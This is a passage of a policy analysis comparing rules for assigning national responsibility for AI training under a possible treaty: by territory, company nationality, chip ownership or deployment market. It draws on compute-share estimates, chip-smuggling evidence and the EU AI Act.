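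China's treatment of Manus shows how far a government can go. Meta's acquisition of Manus was the first completed deal that China had ordered companies to undo under its foreign-investment review rules, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). The companies complied, and by September Manus was again operating independently under its founders. In October its parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Manus, which had left China, may also be moving part of its business back. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) cites a June report that it was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a listing in Hong Kong.

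However, China had unusual leverage. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country since March. A government would have much less leverage over a company whose founders, staff and assets had all gone abroad. Undoing the deal was also slow and perhaps incomplete. According to the Chambers analysis, it is doubtful that companies can fully delete data they have already shared. Technical knowledge probably can't be fully erased either.

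The broader tests make outcomes less certain. The Chambers analysis finds China's approach hard to evade through corporate structuring but also hard to predict, because nobody can say in advance how much connection with China is enough. A treaty could reduce this uncertainty by using the ultimate parent as its normal test and effective control only when a company had recently moved. That would leave few disputed cases, though some might involve the largest developers.

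No test of company nationality covers people who resign and start a new company in another country, since the new company has no corporate link to the old one. Published weights are another gap. The diffusion rule left them uncontrolled, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *The Parting Blow*. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the developer's home state can order it to stop further work but can't recall the copies.

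## The chip-ownership rule: the home state of whoever owns the hardware

The chip-ownership rule holds the chip owner's home state responsible. Developers that move their headquarters and researchers who leave to start a company abroad still need chips, and few companies own enough for a frontier training run. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the American data-centre companies known as hyperscalers, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

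These companies could also do much of the work a treaty would require. To send a bill, a cloud company has to know which customer rented which chips and for how long. It can also cut a customer off remotely, without the host state's help. Richardson and colleagues cite a proposal by Heim and colleagues for the companies that operate data centres to act as record-keepers, verifiers of AI companies' commitments on compute, and enforcers. There is some precedent for governments acting abroad through companies, since both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

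Cloud companies currently keep most of these records private. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served companies headquartered in China, and none would answer. The Biden administration proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have required cloud companies to identify such customers, but ChinaTalk was still calling for one in 2026. A treaty based on ownership would need a similar requirement in every country with large chip owners.

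### Owner, operator or maker

A treaty could apply the same idea to the company that operates the data centre or the company that makes the chips. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) similarly divides a country's control over compute into three levels: how much compute is on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. The first level matches the territorial rule. The second covers both owners and operators, because the large cloud companies in the paper's survey are usually both.

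The survey covered nine cloud providers with about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 33 countries had AI chips in these providers' data centres, but only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centres run by their own companies. Most of the 33 would have a share under the territorial rule but none under the chip-ownership rule. The survey leaves out smaller local providers, so it probably understates domestic ownership in some countries.

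The chips' owner and the data center's operator can also be different companies. Richardson and colleagues count Equinix as an American operator, but its customers often install their own servers in its buildings. At Stargate UAE, the Emirati company G42 probably owns the chips, so the ownership variant would attribute models trained there to the Emirates. If Oracle runs the site, the operator variant would attribute them to the United States. The maker variant would also attribute them to the United States, because Nvidia designed the chips.

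The maker variant would attribute almost all AI development to the United States. ChinaTalk's counts of Chinese-designed chips add up to about 900,000 H100-equivalents, or 4 to 5% of the world's compute, and American companies designed nearly all the rest. The United States would be responsible for about half of the compute inside China. The American share may grow, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

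The table compares the variants with the territorial rule. The estimates use different methods and dates, so small differences mean little.

| Approximate share of AI compute (%) | United States | China | All others and unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | 72 | 10 | 18 |
| Owner of the chips | at least 78 | 5 to 10 | up to 17 |
| Operator of the data centre | 76 | at least 2 | up to 22 |
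| Designer of the chips | 95 | 4 to 5 | under 1 |

The American share under this rule combines the hyperscalers' 71% with the holdings of two other large companies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave together had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 7% of the world's compute. Including smaller American owners would raise the total.

The maker variant also has a practical weakness, because a chip maker can refuse to sell more chips but usually can't control how customers use the ones it has sold. The word "maker" is ambiguous too, because companies in Taiwan manufacture most of the chips that Nvidia designs. If a treaty defined the maker as the manufacturer, Taiwan would be responsible for most of the world's AI training, even though many governments don't recognise it as a state.

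### How much Chinese companies own

Epoch estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, but about 10% of it is in China. Most of the difference comes from chips that the ownership estimate leaves out, because it counts only the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers bought through official channels. Smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points. Chips from smaller Chinese makers, such as Alibaba and Baidu, would add about 1 more, based on ChinaTalk's counts. Together these would bring the total to 9 to 10%. The close match may be partly coincidence, because the location estimate runs into 2026 and relies on customs records, which probably capture only some of the smuggling.

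The 11% figure from Europe 2031 measures electrical power and comes from the same ownership data as the 5% figure, so its closeness to the location estimate is a coincidence. If both figures are right, Chinese-owned chips do less than half as much computation per watt as the rest of the world's. The chips Nvidia weakened to comply with American export controls probably explain part of this gap. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of one such chip, the H20, which together have the computing power of about 224,000 H100s.

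The choice of unit could therefore double China's obligation. A treaty that counted computing power from official sales, including those of the smaller Chinese makers, would attribute 6 or 7% of the world's total to China. If it also counted smuggled chips, China's share would be about the same as under the territorial rule.

### Who operates data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues provide the best evidence on operators. They used the AI search tool Perplexity to look for data-centre projects in 193 countries, then checked the results by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. For each project they recorded the host country and, where they could, the operator's nationality. Few projects had disclosed chip counts, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of compute.

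| Operator's nationality | Projects (%) | Investment (%) | AI projects (%) | AI investment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18 | 48 | 27 | 56 |
| Chinese | 8 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Same as host country (other than China) | 10 | 11 | 16 | 19 |
| Other foreign | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not identified | 53 | 36 | 48 | 25 |

American companies operated less than a fifth of the projects but almost half by value, because their projects were much larger. The Chinese figure includes data centres inside China. Outside China, Chinese companies accounted for 1% of the investment, though they were the only identified operators in eight countries, compared with 26 for American companies.

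Richardson and colleagues calculated that the United States could reach about 76% of the world's compute (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). An industry estimate put 54% of the world's compute inside the country, and American companies operate 48% of the investment elsewhere. The calculation counts every data centre in the United States as American, even one with a foreign operator, so it isn't a pure measure of the operator variant.

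The largest uncertainty is the 36% of investment with no identified operator. If American companies operate the same proportion of it as of the rest, about three quarters, the total rises from 76% to 89%. Fuller data on China would probably lower the total, since the study has few records of Chinese data centres, which American companies are unlikely to run. The data end in the third quarter of 2024. Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, so most of the chips now in use are newer than the study, although the study did include planned projects.

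The findings suggest that host states may gain little authority under this rule from building data centres. Foreign companies operated the data centres that accounted for about 53% of the investment in the study. However, Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate with host states before using its operators to regulate data centres abroad. A treaty could settle the terms in advance, but a host would probably want something in return for giving up authority over a site that uses its land and electricity.

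### One company's chips and another company's model

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists only American companies as their main suppliers. The United States would therefore usually be responsible for the two developers' models under either the chip-ownership rule or the company-nationality rule.

The rules diverge when a developer rents chips from a foreign owner. Suppose Oracle owns a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and rents it to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A model trained there would be Malaysian under the territorial rule, Chinese under the company-nationality rule and American under the chip-ownership rule. The United States could order Oracle to end the rental, but it would have no comparable power over ByteDance's staff in China or over a model the company had already copied elsewhere.

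ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It identifies ByteDance's arrangement with Oracle in Johor as the largest uncertainty. If American companies own most of these chips, the rule would give the United States considerable authority over Chinese AI development. But if the treaty also had national compute limits, anything Chinese developers trained on them would count against the American limit. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use this compute for large-scale training, because of delays over long distances. That objection seems weak, since training generally tolerates distance better than serving users does.

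An owner's records may also be less complete than the argument for the rule assumes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Microsoft gets some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers. The owner of those chips would have a record of Microsoft, but not necessarily of the developer using them. A developer can also split its work among several suppliers, so that no single owner has a full record. Even an owner that knows its customer may know only how much compute the customer used, not what it was for.

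Closer inspection would create a conflict of interest, because some owners compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while developing rival models. If the rule made owners check what their customers were training, Google would gain access to a competitor's confidential work and have a reason to judge it strictly. A government inspector could do the checking instead, but the rule would then lose some of the convenience of relying on companies.

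### If developers buy their own chips

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are interested in owning compute, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPU chips in 2026. As developers own more of the chips they use, the chip-ownership rule gives results closer to those of the company-nationality rule. If an American developer that now rents from American companies bought its own chips, the United States would still be the responsible state, but the treaty's members could no longer rely on an independent company that keeps its own records and can cut the developer off.

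Buying chips would change which state is responsible if the buyer and the current owner have different home states. If OpenAI bought G42's chips in Abu Dhabi, responsibility for the models trained on them would pass from the United Arab Emirates to the United States, even if nothing at the site changed. Similarly, China would become responsible if a Chinese developer bought the chips it rented in Malaysia, but American export controls make such a purchase difficult.

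A developer that owns its chips may also start renting them to others. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of its compute. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A treaty would therefore have to attribute each training run to whoever owned the chips at the time.

### Shared and hidden ownership

Selling a chip is much easier than moving a data centre. A developer facing strict rules could sell its chips to a company in a state outside the treaty, then rent them back without unplugging them. An ultimate-parent test, like the one for developers, would catch a sale to the developer's own subsidiary but not one to an independent investor, so the treaty would need a separate rule for chips that their former owner still controls.

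Ordinary financing also makes ownership hard to define. Epoch attributes chips to the company that appears to control them, without applying a strict legal test. For example, xAI and outside investors jointly own the Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee, but Epoch assigns all of it to xAI. Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will also have joint owners. A treaty could divide the burden by ownership stake, making a 30% investor's home state responsible for 30% of the model. Dividing authority this way would work less well, and a passive investor may know nothing about the training.

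Some owners are much harder to identify. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed has a complicated set of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. A treaty that attributed chips to the state where their owner is registered would assign Megaspeed's to Singapore, while an ultimate-parent test might assign them to China if investigators could identify the parent.

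It is also unclear where all of Megaspeed's chips are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a press investigation that found imports of at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, whereas Nvidia's checks found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the missing chips went to China, a register based on import records would still list them under Megaspeed, and the rule would assign responsibility to the wrong state.

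Epoch's estimate of smuggling into China suggests how much such a register could miss. Its median, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about as much compute as xAI had at the time. Under the same assumptions as the earlier table of training runs, the smuggled chips could together complete about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, three times the invented model's training compute. This is a theoretical maximum, because the chips are spread across many buyers and Nvidia would not service large clusters of them. Even the low end of Epoch's range, 290,000, would be enough for a frontier run if one developer could collect and connect the chips.

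### Registering and locating chips

Defenders of the rule can reply that these gaps reflect weak enforcement. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the American think tank CNAS, says better enforcement can curtail smuggling. C4ADS also calls for meaningful checks on who uses chips after they are sold.

One proposal is to register every advanced chip. The maker would record each serial number and the first buyer, and each later owner would have to record any resale, loss or disposal. The treaty could hold the last registered owner's state responsible until a new owner accepted the transfer. Singapore would then remain responsible for any chips that Megaspeed couldn't account for, and would have a strong reason to investigate. Because a few companies design nearly all advanced chips, the initial records would be fairly easy to collect.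 Smuggling appears to run mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies, so inspectors could concentrate on those rather than on hyperscalers.

A register still depends on honest reports, so other proposals would use the chips to help confirm their location. A trusted server at a known place sends a coded message, and the chip returns an answer that only it can produce. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 km away. An owner could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer. The method would fail if someone extracted the chip's secret key and used it elsewhere, and it can't locate a chip that is switched off or was never equipped for the test.

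Location checks would not show who owns a chip. They could confirm that a registered chip was still in Johor, but they would miss a secret sale to a new owner who left it there. A treaty would still need company records and, for large sites, inspections. Nvidia already carries out some inspections. Epoch describes a $120 million order, supposedly for a Chinese electrical appliance company, that was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff. Chinese-designed chips would need equivalent checks, which would require the cooperation of Huawei and the Chinese government.

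## The deployment-market rule: the states where the model is used

The deployment-market rule depends only on where people use a model. A developer can't move its customers, and it wouldn't change the result by training abroad, changing its home state, or selling its chips and renting them back. In the invented example, the rule would still attribute 30% of the model to the United States and 15% to India if all the training took place in Abu Dhabi.

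A treaty could adopt either of two versions of the rule, which rest on quite different arguments. In the burden version, the states where the model is used take on obligations because their demand pays for development. In the authority version, they gain a recognised right to set conditions for entry to their markets.

### Responsibility because of demand

The case for the burden version is that frontier models exist because people want to use them. Developers pay for expensive training runs because they expect customers to cover the cost, and revenue from one model helps to fund the next. If a country's people and companies benefit from a model, it seems unfair to put the whole burden on the country that hosts the data centre or the developer. Consumption-based carbon accounting applies similar reasoning to imported goods. The burden could also give countries a reason to prefer models that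 took less compute to train, for example if India had to count part of the training compute of every model it used against a national limit.

However, a country that stops using a model does not reduce the training that produced it. Suppose India blocked the invented model after its release. India's share would fall from 15% to zero and the remaining users' shares would grow, with the American share rising from 30% to about 35%, but the model would still have taken 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Lower demand might shrink later training runs, though the effect would be slow, and small for countries that bring in little revenue. Investors also fund much of frontier development in the hope of future profits, so today's customers are only part of the demand.

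A state where a model is used usually can't inspect or stop the model's training. It could realistically take on only duties it can carry out at home, such as reporting how much its people use a model, restricting sales of a forbidden one, or helping to pay for inspections elsewhere.

### Conditions for entering a market

The authority version starts from the risks to users. Governments already require foreign makers of medicines and cars to meet domestic safety standards. A government can do the same with AI models without permission from the developer's home state or the host of the data centre, because a developer that wants revenue from its market has to comply. Caputo and colleagues argue that well-designed domestic law can influence foreign developers in this way without necessarily raising hard questions about jurisdiction abroad. They call the British version a "London Effect".

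Unlike the right to stop a training run, market authority is also easy for states to divide, because each can close its own market and leave the others open. The authority version of the rule therefore needs no formula for dividing a model into shares.

The rule's main weakness is that a state's influence depends on how much its market is worth to the developer. A company might change a model to keep its European customers, but leave a small country rather than do the same there. Excluding a model also hurts the country's own users, and it doesn't protect them from people who use the model elsewhere, for example to attack computers across a border. The rule also gives a state no right to obtain a model. When the United States made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026, European governments could not have restored the service by changing their market rules.

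### The EU AI Act

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. An American developer that sells in the EU is therefore covered even if it has no staff, offices or chips there. A model trained in France and sold only in Asia is probably outside the Act's rules for models, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

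The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which broadly means those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the law presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and can change the threshold as technology develops. The threshold applies to all of a model's training compute, whatever fraction of its users are European. The invented model's training compute is 100 times the threshold, so its developer would have the full set of duties even though only 20% of use is in the EU.

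Some of these duties begin before a model is on sale. The Commission explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that providers must notify it once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that these assessments cover the model's whole lifecycle, including before release. The *Global AI Governance Overview* adds that the copyright limits in the Act's voluntary Code of Practice apply to training data from anywhere in the world. The EU can therefore influence training in Texas, but only if the developer intends to sell the model in Europe.

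The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The Commission can demand information, test a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the limit depends on worldwide turnover, a developer that earned a tenth of its revenue in the EU could lose 30% of its annual EU revenue in one fine. The Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

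The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the Act shortly before these powers began. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but left the Commission's exclusive power over general-purpose models in place. With some exceptions, it also made the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, the sole supervisor of AI systems when the same corporate group develops both the system and the underlying model. This should cover most chatbots that large developers sell under their own names. A developer will usually face one European authority instead of 27 national ones, so it is reasonable for a treaty to count the EU as a single market.

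It is uncertain how firmly the Office will use its powers. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and keep its formal powers for cases where those fail. Before the amendments passed, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cited a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The amended Act requires the Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process.

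California's SB 942, which applies based on where users are, shows that a market doesn't have to be a country to have this kind of authority. But California is also home to several frontier developers, so it is harder to tell how much of its influence comes from its market.

### Where people use AI

No organisation publishes a full account of AI use by country. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which studies samples of conversations on Claude.ai, its service for individual users. In its September 2025 report, the United States accounted for 21.6% of use, well ahead of India in second place. A later Anthropic study of India, based on about a million conversations in one week of November 2025, put India's share at 5.8%, again second to the United States. Anthropic (2026) lists Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea as the next largest users, and found that use was spread about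 as unevenly around the world in November as in August.

If other developers had a similar pattern of use, the deployment-market rule would make the United States responsible for little more than a fifth of each model, even though it has most of the world's AI compute, whether counted by location or by ownership. Countries with little or no frontier training would be responsible for most of the rest.

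India also shows that a country with a large population can have a large share of total use even if use per person is low. In use relative to working-age population, it ranked 101st of the 116 countries with enough data. Denmark's use was about twice what would be expected from its population, but its total was much smaller than India's.

These figures have serious limits as a basis for a treaty. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the data can't show China's share of worldwide use. Other developers may have different customers. The November sample includes free and paid individual accounts but leaves out businesses that connect their own software to Claude. It locates users by internet address, which people can disguise. It also counts each conversation equally, regardless of its length or what the user paid.

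OpenAI (2026) announced in February that India had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, which is the best figure for OpenAI's use there. The announcement didn't include a worldwide total, so it doesn't establish India's share of users.

Even with complete data, it would not always be clear which country was using a model. India is the world's largest exporter of IT services, and 45.2% of its Claude.ai tasks relate to software, a higher proportion than in any other country. When a programmer in Bangalore uses Claude to write software for a German bank, the treaty could count the use as Indian because the programmer is there, or as German because the bank pays for the result. The programmer's location is much easier to measure, but counting the use as German fits better with the argument that responsibility should follow demand.

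The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, estimates that the United States supplies 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. The figure is only a rough guide to trade in AI, because it includes storage and many other services unrelated to AI. But it suggests that the deployment-market rule would give most countries authority mainly over American companies.

### Dividing one training run among many markets

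A developer trains a model once and can then sell it in every country. Unlike the emissions from making a particular tonne of imported steel, the training can't be assigned to a single market, such as India or Europe. The burden version therefore needs a key, a measure of use that determines each country's share. The obvious candidates are revenue, the number of users, and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

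The choice of measure can make a country's obligation many times larger or smaller. Suppose a developer with a 10²⁷ FLOP model has 500 million weekly users, who exchange 10 trillion tokens with the model each week and bring in $25 billion a year. The table divides these invented totals among countries.

| Key | United States | India | Elsewhere | India's share | India's obligation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
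| Weekly users | 100 million | 100 million | 300 million | 20% | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Tokens per week | 3 trillion | 1 trillion | 6 trillion | 10% | 10²⁶ |
| Revenue per year | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $14.5 billion | 2% | 2 × 10²⁵ |

For the same model and customers, India's obligation is ten times as large under the user key as under the revenue key. The American share is 20% by users, 30% by tokens and 40% by revenue. India would therefore prefer the revenue key, and the United States would prefer the user key.

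A low revenue share for India is plausible. Lower-middle-income countries, the World Bank group that includes India, bought 2% of American cloud exports in 2023, while high-income countries bought 84%. India's share of tokens is harder to guess. A later Anthropic report found that, among work-related conversations, those about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median and a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median, a ratio of roughly 15 to 1. Because Indians use Claude so much for software, India's share of tokens could be higher than its share of conversations, unlike in the table.

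Revenue fits the burden version best, since the argument for that version is that customers pay for development. Companies also keep sales records that tax authorities can audit. But a developer could bill its foreign customers through a subsidiary in another country, as technology companies often have for tax reasons, so the treaty would have to assign revenue by the customer's location. Revenue also leaves out free users, and AI revenue is hard to separate when a company includes AI in a larger product such as a search engine.

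Counting users is simple, but it gives the same weight to someone who asks for a recipe once a week and a company that runs AI agents all day. Counting tokens comes closer to measuring how much work a model does, but tokens are a poor common unit because developers divide text into them differently, and many models need more tokens for Hindi than for the same text in English. Developers hold nearly all the data on users and tokens, so a treaty body would need access to their records to check either count.

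The choice of key also affects how closely a state's obligation matches its influence over the developer. In the example, the user key makes India responsible for a fifth of the model, but if India threatened to close its market, the developer would risk only 2% of its revenue. A country with many users and low spending could therefore have a large obligation and little influence over the developer.

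### Models used only inside their developer

The rule has no market shares to go by until a model is released. Developers keep some models unreleased for months, and could keep one unreleased permanently. According to Pistillo, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Developers can also use their best models to design and train the next ones, which Pistillo describes as potentially concerning. A developer could therefore use a model for important and risky work that the rule would not attribute to any state.

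The EU AI Act does not fully settle whether it covers internal use. Pistillo finds several arguments that it does. The Act's definition of putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU, and the Act also applies when people in the EU use a system's output. However, the Act excludes development before release and systems that exist solely for scientific research. Pistillo argues that the Act covers internal use unless the model is purely for scientific research, and that the exclusion for development applies only to work done before internal use begins. A developer could still argue that a model that only does AI research qualifies for the research exclusion.

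General-purpose models face a further test. A recital of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, says the duties for models don't apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the duties do apply to internal use that is essential to such a product or service, or that affects people's rights in the EU. That might include a secret model that a developer relies on to build its next commercial one. Even on this reading, the EU needs some connection with its own territory or people, so it would have no obvious claim over a model that an American company used only in California for work that never reached Europe.

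California's SB 53 deals with the problem more directly by requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. California is well placed to enforce this against developers based there, but a country that is only a market for their products would have much less power to find out what they were doing internally.

One reply is to treat the developer as its own customer and count internal use at its seat. Every model would then have a state responsible for it. For unreleased models, the result would be almost the same as under the company-nationality rule, including the dispute over whether Google DeepMind is British or American. A revenue key would give internal use no weight once the first outside customer had paid, because a developer doesn't pay itself for using its own model, but a token key would continue to count internal use after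 release.

Alternatively, the treaty could have a second rule that attributes unreleased models to the host state or the developer's home state, and moves the responsibility to the using states on release. Under a national compute limit, the invented model would then count as 10²⁷ FLOP against the American limit before its release and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP afterwards. This would give the United States an incentive to let the developer release the model early, because doing so would make room for more training under its limit. The using states would then bear a burden for training they had no chance to prevent. Fixing the burden permanently before release would remove this incentive, but it would leave the deployment-market rule with only its authority version.

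### Downloadable models

Downloadable models, by contrast, can have millions of users and no seller. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, it may receive no money from users and have no record of who they are or how many tokens they use. Download counts don't reliably measure use, since one person may download a model and never run it, while a company may run a single copy for thousands of customers.

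EU law sometimes treats publishing a model as entering the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of how a company can make a model available in the EU as part of its commercial activity include a public catalogue or repository. Open-source models are exempt from some duties, but the *Global AI Governance Overview* notes that they lose these exemptions if they have systemic risk. A Chinese company that published a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore have the same safety duties under EU law as OpenAI, even if it sold nothing in Europe.

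The developer can avoid these duties fairly easily. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the original developer remains responsible when another company builds its model into a product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. A line in the licence might be enough to move the duties to whichever company brought the model into Europe, and individuals could still download it. Even if the developer accepted responsibility, the Commission might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets, and neither the Commission nor the developer's home state could recall published copies.

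Caputo and colleagues recognise that regulators find it harder to attribute the harms of open models to their developers. They suggest that Britain offer free evaluations and safety certificates to encourage these developers to take part. This could work for a developer that wants its model to have a good reputation abroad, but it gives the state where the model is used no power over a developer that declines.

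A treaty could recover some of the missing data from cloud companies that host downloadable models and charge for access. Many people use the models this way, and the host has customers, revenue and token counts even if the developer has none. The treaty could count this use in the normal way, but it would still miss anyone who ran a model on their own hardware, including the people with the most reason to avoid being counted.

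For the remaining use, the simplest solution is to make the developer's home state responsible whenever nobody can measure the market. This fallback would also cover unreleased models, so the treaty would need only one additional rule. But it would treat free models more harshly than commercial ones. If a Chinese developer published a 10²⁷ FLOP model and most people ran it privately, China would be responsible for nearly all of it, while the United States would be responsible for only 30% of an equally large model that an American developer sold around the world.

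## State by state: who gains and who loses

Each cell below gives the percentage of the world total that a rule would attribute to a state or group, with the year of the data. Figures in italics are guesses, and the rest come from published estimates. The Gulf hosts are the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and India represents the importing states.

| Share attributed (%) | Territorial rule | Company-nationality rule | Chip-ownership rule | Deployment-market rule |
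|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 (2022–26) | *70–95 (2025)* | at least 78 (2025) | 22 (2025) |
| China | 10 (2022–26) | *5–30 (2025)* | 5–10 (2025) | *5–20 (2026)* |
| EU | under 5 (2025) | *under 2 (2026)* | *under 5 (2025)* | *10–25 (2026)* |
| Gulf hosts | *under 2 (2026)* | *under 1 (2026)* | *under 2 (2026)* | *1–3 (2026)* |
| India | *under 2 (2026)* | *under 1 (2026)* | *under 1 (2026)* | 6 (2025) |

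Only seven of the 20 cells rest on published estimates, and the columns measure different things. The territorial and chip-ownership columns cover all AI chips, whatever their use. The company-nationality column covers only the compute that frontier developers use, a much smaller total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five largest American developers together probably used less than half. The deployment-market column is based on conversations on Claude.ai. Differences of a few points between columns therefore mean little, but the 50-point difference between the American figures for territory and deployment is probably too large to result from differences in method alone.

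The guesses vary in quality. Under the company-nationality rule, Poleg's chart leaves almost nothing for states other than the United States and China. If China's frontier developers used every chip available to Chinese companies, at home or rented abroad, they would have 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's compute, compared with 6.1 million for the five American developers. China's share would then be 29%. This is an upper limit, and the true figure is probably much lower because these chips also do a great deal of other work.

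*Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) cites an industry count of about 1 GW of data centres installed or under construction in the Gulf at the end of 2024, mostly for ordinary cloud computing. The world had roughly 30 GW of AI capacity at the start of 2026. The Indian government's AI programme has about 38,000 GPU-equivalents, according to the Middle East Institute. That is around 0.2% of the world total if each matches an H100, though private companies have more. The ownership figures for the EU, the Gulf and India are especially weak because Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the smaller owners.

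Economic size gives a rough guide to use. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share of world GDP at about 25%, which is the upper limit for the EU's share of use. The Gulf economies make up roughly 2% of world GDP. China's share is harder to estimate because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests a Chinese share below 10% if the treaty measures use by revenue. Counting users would probably give a much higher figure. The American and Indian figures leave China out of the total. If China accounted for 15% of world use, the American share would fall from 21.6% to about 18%, and India's from 5.8% to about 5%.

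### From territory to deployment

Replacing the territorial rule with the deployment-market rule would reduce the American share from 72% to 22% and raise India's by 4 to 6 percentage points. If the treaty covered 10²⁸ FLOP of frontier training in a year, the American obligation would fall from 7.2 × 10²⁷ to 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while India's would at least triple, from under 2 × 10²⁶ to about 6 × 10²⁶. Countries other than India, including EU members, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea, would take on most of the American reduction.

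These figures let us rank the rules for each state. A state should prefer a small share if attribution imposes a burden and a large one if it confers authority, but in the second case it should also care which foreign governments gain authority over its own companies. The rankings below are inferences from the shares and from what governments have done, not declared negotiating positions.

### The United States

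If attribution is a burden, the deployment-market rule is by far the best for the United States, followed by the territorial rule. The company-nationality and chip-ownership rules are the worst, but it isn't clear from the data which of them would be the heavier burden. If attribution is authority, the order reverses. The choice among the territorial, company-nationality and chip-ownership rules then matters less, because each would leave the United States in charge of roughly 70% or more of the total.

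The American government has recently acted as though it values authority highly. It ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and it decides which countries can buy the best chips. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes the suspension as a brief experiment, after which the government again let companies decide which customers were safe. The government could presumably intervene again, but for now it leaves much of this authority unused.

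The United States has a gap in its control over who uses American models. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely ties to China's military, but current export law doesn't extend restrictions on a parent to its subsidiaries' use of AI. The United States applied an ultimate-parent test to chip buyers in its abandoned diffusion rule, and would need a similar test for AI customers to have the same reach over models.

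There is less evidence about how the United States would react to a burden. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as the Middle East Institute recounts. A government with that aim would probably resist any national compute limit. If it had to accept one, it would have good reason to argue that some of the compute should be counted against the countries using American models.

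The United States would therefore do best under a combination that divides the burden by deployment and gives authority to the developer's home state. India would then have about 6% of the burden and no say over training. Persuading any importing state to accept a treaty on these terms would be hard.

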